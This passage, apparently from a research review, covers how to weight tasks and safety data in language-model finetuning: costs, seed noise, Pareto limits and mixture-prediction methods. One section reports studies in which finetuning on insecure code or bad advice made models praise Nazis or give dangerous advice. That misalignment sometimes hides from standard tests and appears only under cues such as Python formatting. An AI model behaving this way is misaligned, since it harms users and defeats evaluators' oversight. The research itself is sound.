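| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

The number of safety examples mattered more than how the researchers chose them. With 150 examples, careful selection lowered the harm score about as much as adding another 50 random examples would have. With 500, the advantage had almost disappeared. Selection is therefore most useful when safety examples are scarce or expensive.

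Both abstracts report a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. That reduction matches a variant of the method that lowered the score from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%.

Part of the advantage comes from using only refusals. Bianchi and colleagues' dataset also contains harmless prompts and safe answers that don't refuse, so a random selection includes examples that teach the model little about refusing. Variety also seems to help, probably because refusals about theft alone would teach a model little about self-harm. With 150 examples, choosing equal numbers from each category lowered the harm score from 1.48 to 1.32, and also restricting the selection to refusals lowered it to 1.19. With 100 examples, nearly all the benefit came from using only refusals. Pham and colleagues have not tested why refusals work so well.

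Adding 50 safety examples of any type left usefulness on ordinary instructions about the same. Over-refusal rose noticeably with larger amounts, as in other experiments with safety data.

The main results may show more about creating safety than preserving it, because the Llama 2 model appears to be the pretrained version, which has had no safety training. With 100 examples, varied refusals also led to lower harm scores than random examples in two models that had already learned to follow instructions (0.70 versus 0.83 for Llama 3, and 0.97 versus 1.09 for Qwen2.5). Pham and colleagues don't report how these models scored before finetuning, so it is unclear how much of their original safety the models kept.

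Safety examples also need to cover the forms that harmful requests can take. Jan and colleagues added 20% safety data to each finetuning set. They tried Bianchi and colleagues' examples, which mostly ask for text, and a new dataset that also covers code, translation and classification. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered after finetuning on code.

| Safety data added | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
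|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Mostly text requests | 0% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| All four kinds of request | 0% | 14% | 0% | 18% |

With the broader dataset, the share of harmless task prompts that the models answered fell by 4 percentage points or less in ten of twelve cases, and by about 12 points in the other two, both with Gemini. However, these prompts resembled the models' training data, so they would be a weak test of over-refusal on borderline requests.

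### How much flawed data is too much?

The finetuning data discussed so far was harmless, but real datasets also contain mistakes and bad advice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after finetuning on insecure code, sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

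In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. They finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones, and then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, but for insecure code the share had to reach 75%.

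These figures are not safe limits. Wang and colleagues point out that in earlier work, much smaller shares of deliberately corrupted data changed models' behaviour. Because the total was always 6,000 examples, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number. Some examples also matter more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's behaviour, can find those that contribute most to misalignment.

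Wang and colleagues also found a warning sign at much lower shares of bad data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the misaligned models. The pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test.

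### Does dilution remove the problem?

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that diluting bad data can hide the resulting misalignment from standard tests without removing it. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and good chatbot conversations, then asked the models eight unrelated questions, with and without a system prompt telling them to format their answers as Python strings. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

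| Insecure code in the mixture | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Standard | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models finetuned on mixtures with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers to the Python-format prompts, so there was no clear threshold below which the bad data was harmless. Most of the effect was already present at 20%.

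The models appear to have learned to behave badly in one context and well in another, and code is easy to tell apart from conversation. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, and their models did misbehave in ordinary tests when 75% of the code was insecure. This may be because the good and bad examples did not obviously differ, although the two research teams also used different questions and graders.

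A cue can separate the contexts even when all the data has the same format. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

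Small percentages like these should be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models finetuned on unusual but non-malicious preferences. By a similar measure, 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that bad data in particular caused the misalignment. The Python-format results are far above this baseline, and the fish result is still notable because the standard versions of the same questions produced no misaligned answers.

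Finetuning a misaligned model on good data works better than mixing that data into the original finetuning. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and finetuned it on about 140 more examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated good data may not remove the original fault.

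Dubiński and colleagues tested the same remedy with up to 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard prompts, but 0.41% of its answers to Python-format prompts were misaligned, compared with none before any finetuning. That rate is far below the 22% from the mixture with 20% insecure code, even though bad examples made up a larger share of the total data here. A developer would have to test the model with prompts that resemble the flawed data to find the remaining misalignment.

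## Why not try every weighting?

Training a model with each candidate weighting, testing them all, and keeping the best can work when there are two or three tasks and the model is small. But the number of weightings grows so fast as tasks are added that training a model with each one becomes impractical.

### Counting the weightings

Suppose a developer divides the total weight into m equal steps and distributes them among T tasks. The number of possible weightings is

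$$\binom{m+T-1}{T-1}.$$

| Tasks | Step size | Weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 66 |
| 5 | 10% | 1,001 |
| 10 | 10% | 92,378 |
| 20 | 5% | about 69 billion |

These counts include weightings that leave some tasks out. If every task must receive at least one step, the number falls to $\binom{m-1}{T-1}$. For ten tasks in steps of 10%, that leaves only the equal weighting, so there is nothing to compare it with.

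A coarse grid also misses the range that matters most for safety data, where much of the improvement comes as the share rises from zero to about 5%. Steps of 1% would cover that range, but ten tasks would then have about 1.7 trillion weightings. Even a rough search that only halves, keeps or doubles each of the ten tasks' current weights would involve about 58,000 different sets of ratios.

### What one trial costs

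Published figures for two open models give an idea of what one SFT run costs. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 32 NVIDIA H100 chips for 6 hours, or 192 chip-hours. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model from the same institute that reasons at length before answering. One SFT run of its 32-billion-parameter version took 256 H100s for 36 hours, or about 9,200 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes, a run costs about $380 for the Tülu model and $18,400 for the Olmo model.

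The table uses these prices to show the cost of trying every weighting in steps of 10%, with three runs of each to allow for chance. It includes only the cost of training.

| Tasks | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $76,000 | $3.6 million |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $55 million |
| 10 | $106 million | $5.1 billion |

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model, including pretraining, at $2.75 million. A full search over just three tasks would cost more than that.

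Evaluation adds to the cost. Each model must be tested on direct and adversarial harmful requests, over-refusal and every skill in the mixture, often with another model grading the answers. In the DPO experiments of *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), evaluation took about 29% of the computing time, including tests of checkpoints saved during training. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it took 410 chip-hours, compared with 234 for training. Smaller models take less computing time to train, but evaluation time doesn't fall in proportion. At 29% of the total, evaluation would raise the cost of the five-task search on the Tülu model from $1.2 million to $1.6 million.

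### When noise hides the difference

Two runs with the same task weights produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any adapter. A search can only find the best weighting if changing the weighting affects the results more than changing the seed does.

Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with several seeds on the same data. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1 over five seeds, but the 70-billion-parameter model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over three. For comparison, the smaller model's average fell by 2.1 points when all the safety data was removed from its mixture, and by 1.9 when all the mathematics data was removed. Moving a few per cent of the weight from one task to another should usually matter much less than removing a dataset.

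The average can hide large changes in a single skill, though. Without the safety data, the model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, a drop too large to mistake for noise. A developer can therefore detect changes like this with few runs by checking each skill's score.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) finetuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. The low-scoring run had often failed to give its answer in the requested format, so the spread may reflect an occasional bad run rather than steady random variation.

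They also calculate how many seeds a fair comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each option needs about

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points for σ, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per option, and one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They could afford neither. Three runs are also too few to pin down σ, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

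Applied to Tülu 3, the formula gives very different answers for the two sizes. The seeds imply a σ of about 0.13 points for the smaller model, so one run of each weighting would reveal a difference of 1 point. For the larger model σ is about 1.3 points, and the same comparison would take more than 35 runs of each weighting. (This estimate also rests on three runs.)

Noise does more harm as the number of candidates grows, because the top score is more likely to come from a lucky run. Suppose 66 weightings are all equally good and σ is 1.3 points. With one run each, the top score will typically be about 3 points above the average by chance. A developer should retrain the winner with new seeds before trusting the improvement.

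Safety scores are noisy too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, finetuned small models on harmless instructions with five seeds per dataset and tested them on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. When they tested the same finetuned model five times, the scores differed enough to change how a researcher might interpret them.

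How much noise to expect depends on the training method and the measure. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports experiments on models trained with eleven mixtures of data about political parties. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on an agreement score, and DPO generally reduced it. Koh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.3 points for ordinary SFT, averaged over ten tasks, with three seeds of one 3-billion-parameter model.

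Validation loss varies less between seeds than most test scores do. In *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), which studies pretraining mixtures, the loss of a 1.17-billion-parameter model varied by at most 0.0085 between three seeds, well below the differences the researchers wanted to detect. A search based on validation loss could therefore use fewer runs, though a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers or less over-refusal.

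### Why one search doesn't settle the matter

Even a perfect search would find the best weights for only one set of conditions. The best weights can change as the data budget grows, for instance because the small datasets start to repeat before the large ones run out.

The best weights can also depend on the pretrained model. Meta found that its smaller Llama 3 model needed a larger share of safety data than its larger one. Lambert and colleagues finetuned several models on the same Tülu 3 mixture. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B then scored 31.5%, and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had seen much more mathematics in pretraining, scored 56.4%. The Qwen model might well do better with less mathematics data and more of something else, but Lambert and colleagues did not search for separate weights for each model.

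A new pretrained model can also require a different learning rate. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1. A higher learning rate can make a model overfit sooner, so task weights that were safe at the old rate may repeat some data too many times at the new one.

Datasets change during development too. Lambert and colleagues added datasets to improve weak skills, shrank some very large ones and removed examples that overlapped with their tests. Each change alters what a given weight means, and each new task enlarges the search. If weights are set in steps of 10%, going from five tasks to six triples the number of weightings to 3,003.

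The weighting that gives the best model after SFT may not give the best one after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. To find out, a developer would have to put every candidate through all these stages. By Koh and colleagues' estimates for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that takes about 31 times as much computation as SFT alone. Prompts may also have to be divided among the stages. Lambert and colleagues did not enlarge their SFT mixture, partly because they had set aside other prompts for preference optimisation.

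### How much searching is affordable?

Monzón Maldonado and colleagues write that for large models an exhaustive search is "out of the question", and mention a team that tried only two weightings in continued pretraining. Large developers can try far more than two in SFT, because it takes little compute compared with pretraining. Koh and colleagues estimate that SFT used about 0.01% of OLMo 2's total training compute.

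By their figures for the 32-billion-parameter version, trying each of the 66 weightings of three tasks once would add about 0.6% to the total training computation, and trying all 1,001 weightings of five tasks would add about 9%. For ten tasks, the search would take nearly nine times as much computation as the rest of the model's training. So a developer of this kind can easily run dozens of trials, and perhaps hundreds, but not a full search over many tasks.

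Trying many weightings takes a larger share of the budget for reasoning models. At the prices above, one SFT run for Olmo 3 cost about 0.7% as much as the whole model, roughly 70 times the share that Koh and colleagues calculated for OLMo 2. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is based on chip time and the other on a theoretical count of operations. But the Olmo 3 examples also contain long written reasoning, which takes more computation to train on. Sixty-six such runs would cost 44% as much as the entire model.

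The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that developing a recipe for finetuning can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. Developers have to divide that compute among task weights, learning rates, new datasets and everything else they want to test. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then used their four parallel SFT runs at 32 billion parameters to compare learning rates.

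A company that finetunes somebody else's model pays nothing for pretraining, so SFT may be most of its computing bill, and 66 trials could cost it nearly 66 times as much as one. It is more likely to be able to afford something like Dou and Yang's five rounds.

### What weighted sums can't reach

Even after trying every weighting, the developer would have to choose among the models on the Pareto front, for example by deciding how much over-refusal to accept in return for fewer harmful answers.

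Some trade-offs may also be unreachable with any weighting of the losses. Suppose only three models are possible, and α is the weight on the first of two losses.

| Model | First loss | Second loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − α |
| B | 1 | 0 | α |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C is on the Pareto front, since A is worse on the second loss and B is worse on the first. But the smaller of α and 1 − α is never more than 0.5, so either A or B always has a lower weighted sum than C. The developer therefore can't find C by trying more weights. If C's losses were both 0.4, C would have the lowest weighted sum for any α between 0.4 and 0.6.

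On a graph of the two losses, C lies on the higher-loss side of the straight line between A and B. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the general rule that minimizing a weighted sum of losses can reach only the convex part of a front, where it bulges towards low losses.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) explains that if every loss is a convex function of the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), varying the weights should be enough to explore the whole front, and no other algorithm can beat well-chosen weights once training has converged. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

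In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyzed linear networks with one layer shared by all tasks and a separate output layer for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once. The front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. They note that the same is true of non-linear networks that are wide enough.

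When a model has fewer units than tasks, the tasks compete for capacity. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extremes, a single shared unit and one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the achievable results form several curved surfaces, and some of the most balanced trade-offs can lie where these surfaces meet. Minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses generally can't reach those points.

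Language models don't clearly belong to either case. They have billions of parameters and can often memorise their finetuning data, which suggests ample capacity. But developers usually stop long before the training loss reaches its minimum, and they care about performance on new prompts. Even a model with ample capacity can't fully fit two datasets that contain contradictory answers to the same prompt. The theory shows that weighted sums could miss a good balance between safety and helpfulness, but not that they do in practice. Hu and colleagues themselves cite several experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat algorithms designed to handle conflicting tasks.

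They propose randomisation as a remedy. In the example, using A for half of all requests and B for the other half gives an average of 0.5 on both losses, which is better than C on both. That may be fine for translation, but it would be a poor way to balance safety. If A refuses everything and B refuses nothing, a user whose harmful request is refused could ask again until B answers. A developer who wants C needs a different objective, such as minimising the larger of the two losses. This selects C because its larger loss is 0.6, while A and B each have a larger loss of 1.

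## Can good weights be predicted from small training runs?

Small training runs can predict weights whose validation loss is close to the lowest that a search would find. It is less certain that those weights also produce a better model, and the published experiments provide little evidence about refusals.

### A formula for the loss on each task

Instead of training a full-size run for every weighting, a developer can train a few small ones, fit a curve to the results and search the curve for its minimum. Li, Liu and Xing developed Data Mixing Optimization, a method of this kind for SFT. They shrink the data but not the model, because they doubt that weights tuned on a small model suit a larger one with different pretraining. Their formula for the validation loss on task i is

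$$L_i\approx C_i\big(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\big)^{-\beta_i}+E_i,$$

where N is the total number of training tokens and $N_i$ the number from task i.

The expression in the large brackets is the task's effective amount of data, which is its own tokens plus a term for transfer from all the other tasks. The constant $k_i$ sets how useful the other tasks' data is. Because $\alpha_i$ is below 1, doubling that data less than doubles the transfer term.

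The exponent $-\beta_i$ produces diminishing returns. With a β of 0.05, doubling the effective data shrinks the first part of the loss by only 3.4%. $C_i$ sets the size of that part, and $E_i$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much data the developer added.

The formula leaves out interference between tasks. The allowance can't be negative, so in the formula, data from other tasks can only help or have no effect. The formula also treats all other data alike, so a token of code counts as much toward mathematics as a token from a refusal.

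### From thirteen small runs to a set of weights

Li and colleagues first applied the method to general instruction following, mathematics and code:

1. Train the model on 660,000 tokens from each task and record its validation losses.
2. Change one task's data to a third, a half, two times or three times that amount, leave the other two alone, and train a new model for each amount.
3. Do the same for the other two tasks, which brings the total to 13 runs.
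4. Fit the five constants for each task to the five losses measured while that task's data varied.
5. Choose a data budget and let a standard optimiser find the shares that minimise the sum of the predicted losses.

The method needs 4T + 1 small runs for T tasks. Ten tasks need 41 small runs, compared with 92,378 full runs for a grid in steps of 10%. The 13 training sets contain about 29 million tokens in total, so the method saves nothing on a budget of 20 million tokens, but it uses only a small fraction of a budget of several hundred million.

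The fit uses five measurements to set five constants, which leaves no data to test whether the formula has the right shape. The runs also can't separate $k_i$ from $\alpha_i$, because the amount of other data stays constant while one task varies. Many pairs of values fit equally well but predict different amounts of transfer at a larger budget.

Li and colleagues published these constants for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

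| Constant | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.1562 | 0.7512 | 0.9820 |
| k | 0.1948 | 0.0401 | 0.1235 |
| α | 0.5288 | 0.4467 | 0.5235 |
| β | 0.0510 | 0.0430 | 0.0439 |
| E | 1.0967 | 1.4934 | 1.2679 |

The following calculation for a budget of 20 million tokens uses these constants but is not in their paper. If N is in tokens, transfer adds only about 1,100 tokens to the millions that instruction following already has, and less to the other two tasks, so it can be ignored. At the minimum, moving a token from one task to another must not lower the total loss. This requires

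$$\frac{C_i\beta_i}{N_i^{\,1+\beta_i}}$$

to be the same for every task. Since β is small, the shares are roughly proportional to $C_i\beta_i$, which gives 44% instruction following, 24% mathematics and 32% code. The exact solution is 40.7%, 25.8% and 33.6%.

Li and colleagues define N in tokens, but the constants make more sense if N counts blocks of 660,000 tokens, because all three curves then give nearly the same value, 2.24, for the first run, which they share. With that unit, transfer has a small effect, and the best shares are about 42%, 26% and 32%.

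These results fit Li and colleagues' plot of the best shares at different budgets, in which the shares change more slowly as the budget grows and then level off, with mathematics keeping a substantial part. In the calculation, every share moves by less than two percentage points between 5 million and 200 million tokens, whichever unit is right. The fitted curves for this model therefore imply that the best weights depend only weakly on the budget, although Li and colleagues stress this dependence and the best mixture in their grid search did change with the budget.

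The curves are also very flat near the minimum. Giving each task a third of the data would raise the predicted total loss by less than 0.1%. An error of a few percentage points in the weights would therefore barely raise the loss here, and finding the exact optimum would gain little.

### How close the predictions came

To test the predictions, Li and colleagues trained models with the predicted weights and with 21 mixtures from a grid of weights in steps of one eighth. They used four Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. Perplexity with the predicted weights was on average 0.66% higher than with the best grid mixture, though it was lower in two of the 12 cases.

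The average gap grew from 0.27% at 5 million tokens to 0.65% at 20 million and 1.08% at 200 million, as expected when predicting further from the small runs. The largest gap, 2.1%, occurred on the smallest model with the largest budget. There, perplexity on instruction following was 4.85, compared with 4.64 for the best grid mixture for that task.

Li and colleagues did not include equal weights in this comparison. The fitted curves are so flat that equal weights might have come about as close to the grid's best.

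They also used the method to plan a medical question-answering model, counting only the validation loss on medical data. For a budget of 10 million tokens, the recommended mix was 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical questions. The model trained on this mix had a perplexity of 5.42, against 5.48 for a model trained only on medical data, and an accuracy of 76.8%, against 76.4%. The standard test has 500 questions, so the difference in accuracy is two answers. The experiment suggests that general instructions could replace most of the medical data without harm, but not that 68% general instructions is better than, say, 40%.

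### Does a lower loss mean a better model?

Li and colleagues next divided the Tülu 3 data into six tasks, including safety, and reweighted them. The data's developers had balanced it through repeated experiments. The table shows each task's share of the tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Weights | General | Knowledge | Mathematics | Code | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
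| Original | 16.4% | 5.8% | 57.8% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Predicted | 19.3% | 16.9% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 15.6% | 25.3% |

The method cut the share of mathematics by more than three quarters and raised the share of safety to more than five times its original value. The next table compares the finished models. Perplexity is the average over the six tasks, and the last column is the average score on six benchmarks.

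| Model | Weights | Perplexity | IFEval | Safety | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 2.162 | 54.5 | 43.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal by tokens | 2.817 | 51.9 | 41.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Equal by examples | 2.773 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Predicted | 2.150 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 2.127 | 65.3 | 47.4 | 61.1 |
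| Llama 3.1 70B | Equal by tokens | 2.244 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Equal by examples | 2.212 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Predicted | 2.080 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Original | 2.165 | 57.7 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Equal by tokens | 2.246 | 61.2 | 56.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Equal by examples | 2.244 | 64.3 | 54.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Predicted | 2.133 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 68.0 |

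The predicted weights gave the lowest perplexity on all three models, but the benchmark gains were less consistent. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted weights beat the original weights by 0.3 points, no more than the spread between seeds that Lambert and colleagues saw in a model of this size. On Qwen2.5, equal weighting by examples had the best benchmark results.

The 2.7-point lead on the larger Llama model depends on a single test. With the original weights, that model scored 44.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, compared with 68.3% with the predicted weights. Without HumanEval, the original weights would have had the highest average, 64.4 against 62.9.

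IFEval scores fell by 6 points on the smaller Llama model and 14 on the larger one, even though the method had greatly increased the share of precise-instruction data. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting. The total amount of data was fixed, so the larger share required more than seven copies of each precise-instruction example on average. The formula counts repeated tokens as new.

Perplexity also did not reliably predict which weighting would do best on the benchmarks. On Qwen2.5, the original weights had the second-lowest perplexity but the lowest benchmark average. On the larger Llama model, equal weighting by tokens had the highest perplexity but nearly matched the best average.

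The mismatch between perplexity and benchmark scores was clearer on Orca, which combines four older instruction collections. Li and colleagues treated each collection as a task. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the predicted weights gave the lowest perplexity of the four weightings (1.643) and the original weights gave the highest (1.668). But the original weights averaged 57.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 54.8 for the predicted weights. Almost all of that gap came from safety, where the original weights scored 51.1 and the predicted weights scored 44.3.

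Li and colleagues explain that the held-out Orca examples did not resemble the benchmarks, and recommend defining tasks by skill so that developers can choose matching validation data. This would help, but the Tülu 3 results show it may not be enough, because those tasks were already defined by skill.

### Predicting weights from similarity between tasks

*Learning What Matters* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2025) proposes TaskPGM, a method that needs no curve for each task. It chooses weights according to how similarly models behave after training on different tasks. The researchers finetuned a specialist model on each of 316 tasks from five instruction collections, including Tülu 3, and then compared all 49,770 pairs of specialists.

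For tasks i and j, let $P_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that specialist i gives to the correct answer y. The main similarity score is

$$S_{ij}=\frac12\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_j}\log\frac{P_i(y\mid x)}{P_j(y\mid x)}+\operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)\in D_i}\log\frac{P_j(y\mid x)}{P_i(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the two datasets. The score is 0 if each specialist predicts the other's answers as well as the other does. If each gives the other's answers half the probability, the score is −0.69. Chanda and colleagues call this pointwise mutual information (PMI).

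An alternative score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the specialists' full probability distributions. This divergence is small when the specialists agree, but the paper uses it directly as a similarity score, so it is unclear which tasks this version favours.

TaskPGM then finds the shares $p_i$ that minimise

$$-a\sum_i S_i\,p_i+\frac b2\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,\qquad S_i=\sum_j S_{ij}.$$

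The first term favours tasks that resemble many others, and the second discourages large shares for tasks that resemble each other. Chanda and colleagues derive a direct formula for the minimum, but it can produce negative shares, which the developer then has to correct.

The best mixture depends heavily on the balance between a and b. Suppose mathematics and code have a similarity of 0.8, safety has a similarity of 0.2 to each, and every task has a similarity of 1 to itself. With the paper's settings, a = 20 and b = 10, the best mixture is half mathematics, half code and no safety data. With a = 5 instead, it is 37% mathematics, 37% code and 27% safety. Safety data is probably unlike most other data, so a method that favors similar tasks could exclude it for that reason alone.

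Chanda and colleagues tested mixtures of 25,000 to 100,000 examples on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for PMI and three simple baselines.

| Model | Examples | Batch size | Random from the pool | Proportional to size | Equal | TaskPGM (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25,000 | 8 | 39.1% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 2 | 50,000 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |
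| Llama 2 | 25,000 | 64 | 40.0% | 39.7% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Mistral | 25,000 | 8 | 45.4% | 43.6% | 43.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral | 50,000 | 8 | 41.8% | 44.1% | 44.5% | 42.3% |

The paper emphasises the first row, in which TaskPGM beat equal sampling by 7.6 points. That lead disappeared when the batch size rose to 64, and on Mistral equal sampling scored higher in both rows. The two leftmost baselines show roughly how noisy the results are. They use essentially the same mixture, because drawing at random from the pool yields each task in proportion to its size on average, yet their scores differ by as much as 3.1 points.

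With 100,000 examples, the PMI version scored 54.8% on Mistral, while random and equal sampling scored about 45%. But the paper lists identical scores for those baselines at batch sizes of 8 and 64, so the runs may not have been comparable. None of the benchmarks measures safety. The results do not justify training 316 specialists, though a developer who already has some could merge them to preview a mixture.

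### Pretraining methods and their successors

Two pretraining methods established the idea of choosing weights with small models. DoReMi trains a small reference model and a second small model, raises the weights of the domains where the second model's loss most exceeds the reference model's, and uses those weights to train a large model. RegMix trains many small models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the weights, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The two methods can choose very different weights. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that RegMix gave 87% of the weight to one collection of web pages, while DoReMi gave it 61%.

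*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found no method in this family consistently beats equal sampling. The study attributed this to formulas that leave out interactions between domains. Model size is another obstacle. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge data grows with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrink.

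Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to finetuning in *CausalMix*, using benchmark scores instead of validation loss. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 512 times, each time on 100,000 Tülu 3 examples with random weights for five tasks, one of them safety. For each run, they recorded the difficulty, complexity and writing style of the available data. A statistical model used those properties to estimate how the benchmark average changes when a task's share rises. One version of CausalMix sets the shares in proportion to the estimated benefits, and the other averages the 100 mixtures with the highest predicted scores out of 100,000 candidates.

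The table gives benchmark averages for the half-billion-parameter model. For Data Mixing Optimization, Tang and colleagues reused published weights instead of fitting new ones.

| Weights | 100,000 examples | 400,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.0 | 30.5 |
| Best of the 512 small runs | 28.0 | 26.1 |
| RegMix | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| DoReMi | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| Data Mixing Optimization | 29.2 | 32.6 |
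| CausalMix, proportional | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| CausalMix, search | 27.9 | 30.7 |

The mixture that scored best among the 512 small runs did 4 points worse than equal weights when the dataset grew. It may have scored best partly by luck, or its advantage may not have carried over to the larger dataset.

With 400,000 examples, nearly all of the two leading methods' lead over equal weights came from the safety score. On the other five skills, equal weights averaged 31.1, Data Mixing Optimization 30.8 and the leading CausalMix version 31.4. The safety score was based only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and contains no harmful requests.

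Tang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples. The search version of CausalMix averaged 62.3 on the benchmarks used to guide the small runs, compared with 60.0 for equal weights. On six benchmarks not used to choose the weights, equal weights had the highest average of all eight weightings, 49.6, and the search version averaged 48.0. Judging by model size and number of examples, the 512 small runs took more than four times as much computation as the final run. That computation would be easier to justify if the same estimates were reused for many later models, as Tang and colleagues intend. In one test of such reuse, they applied the estimates to a new set of long reasoning examples and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. CausalMix averaged 66.7 on mathematics and code, compared with 63.8 for equal weights.

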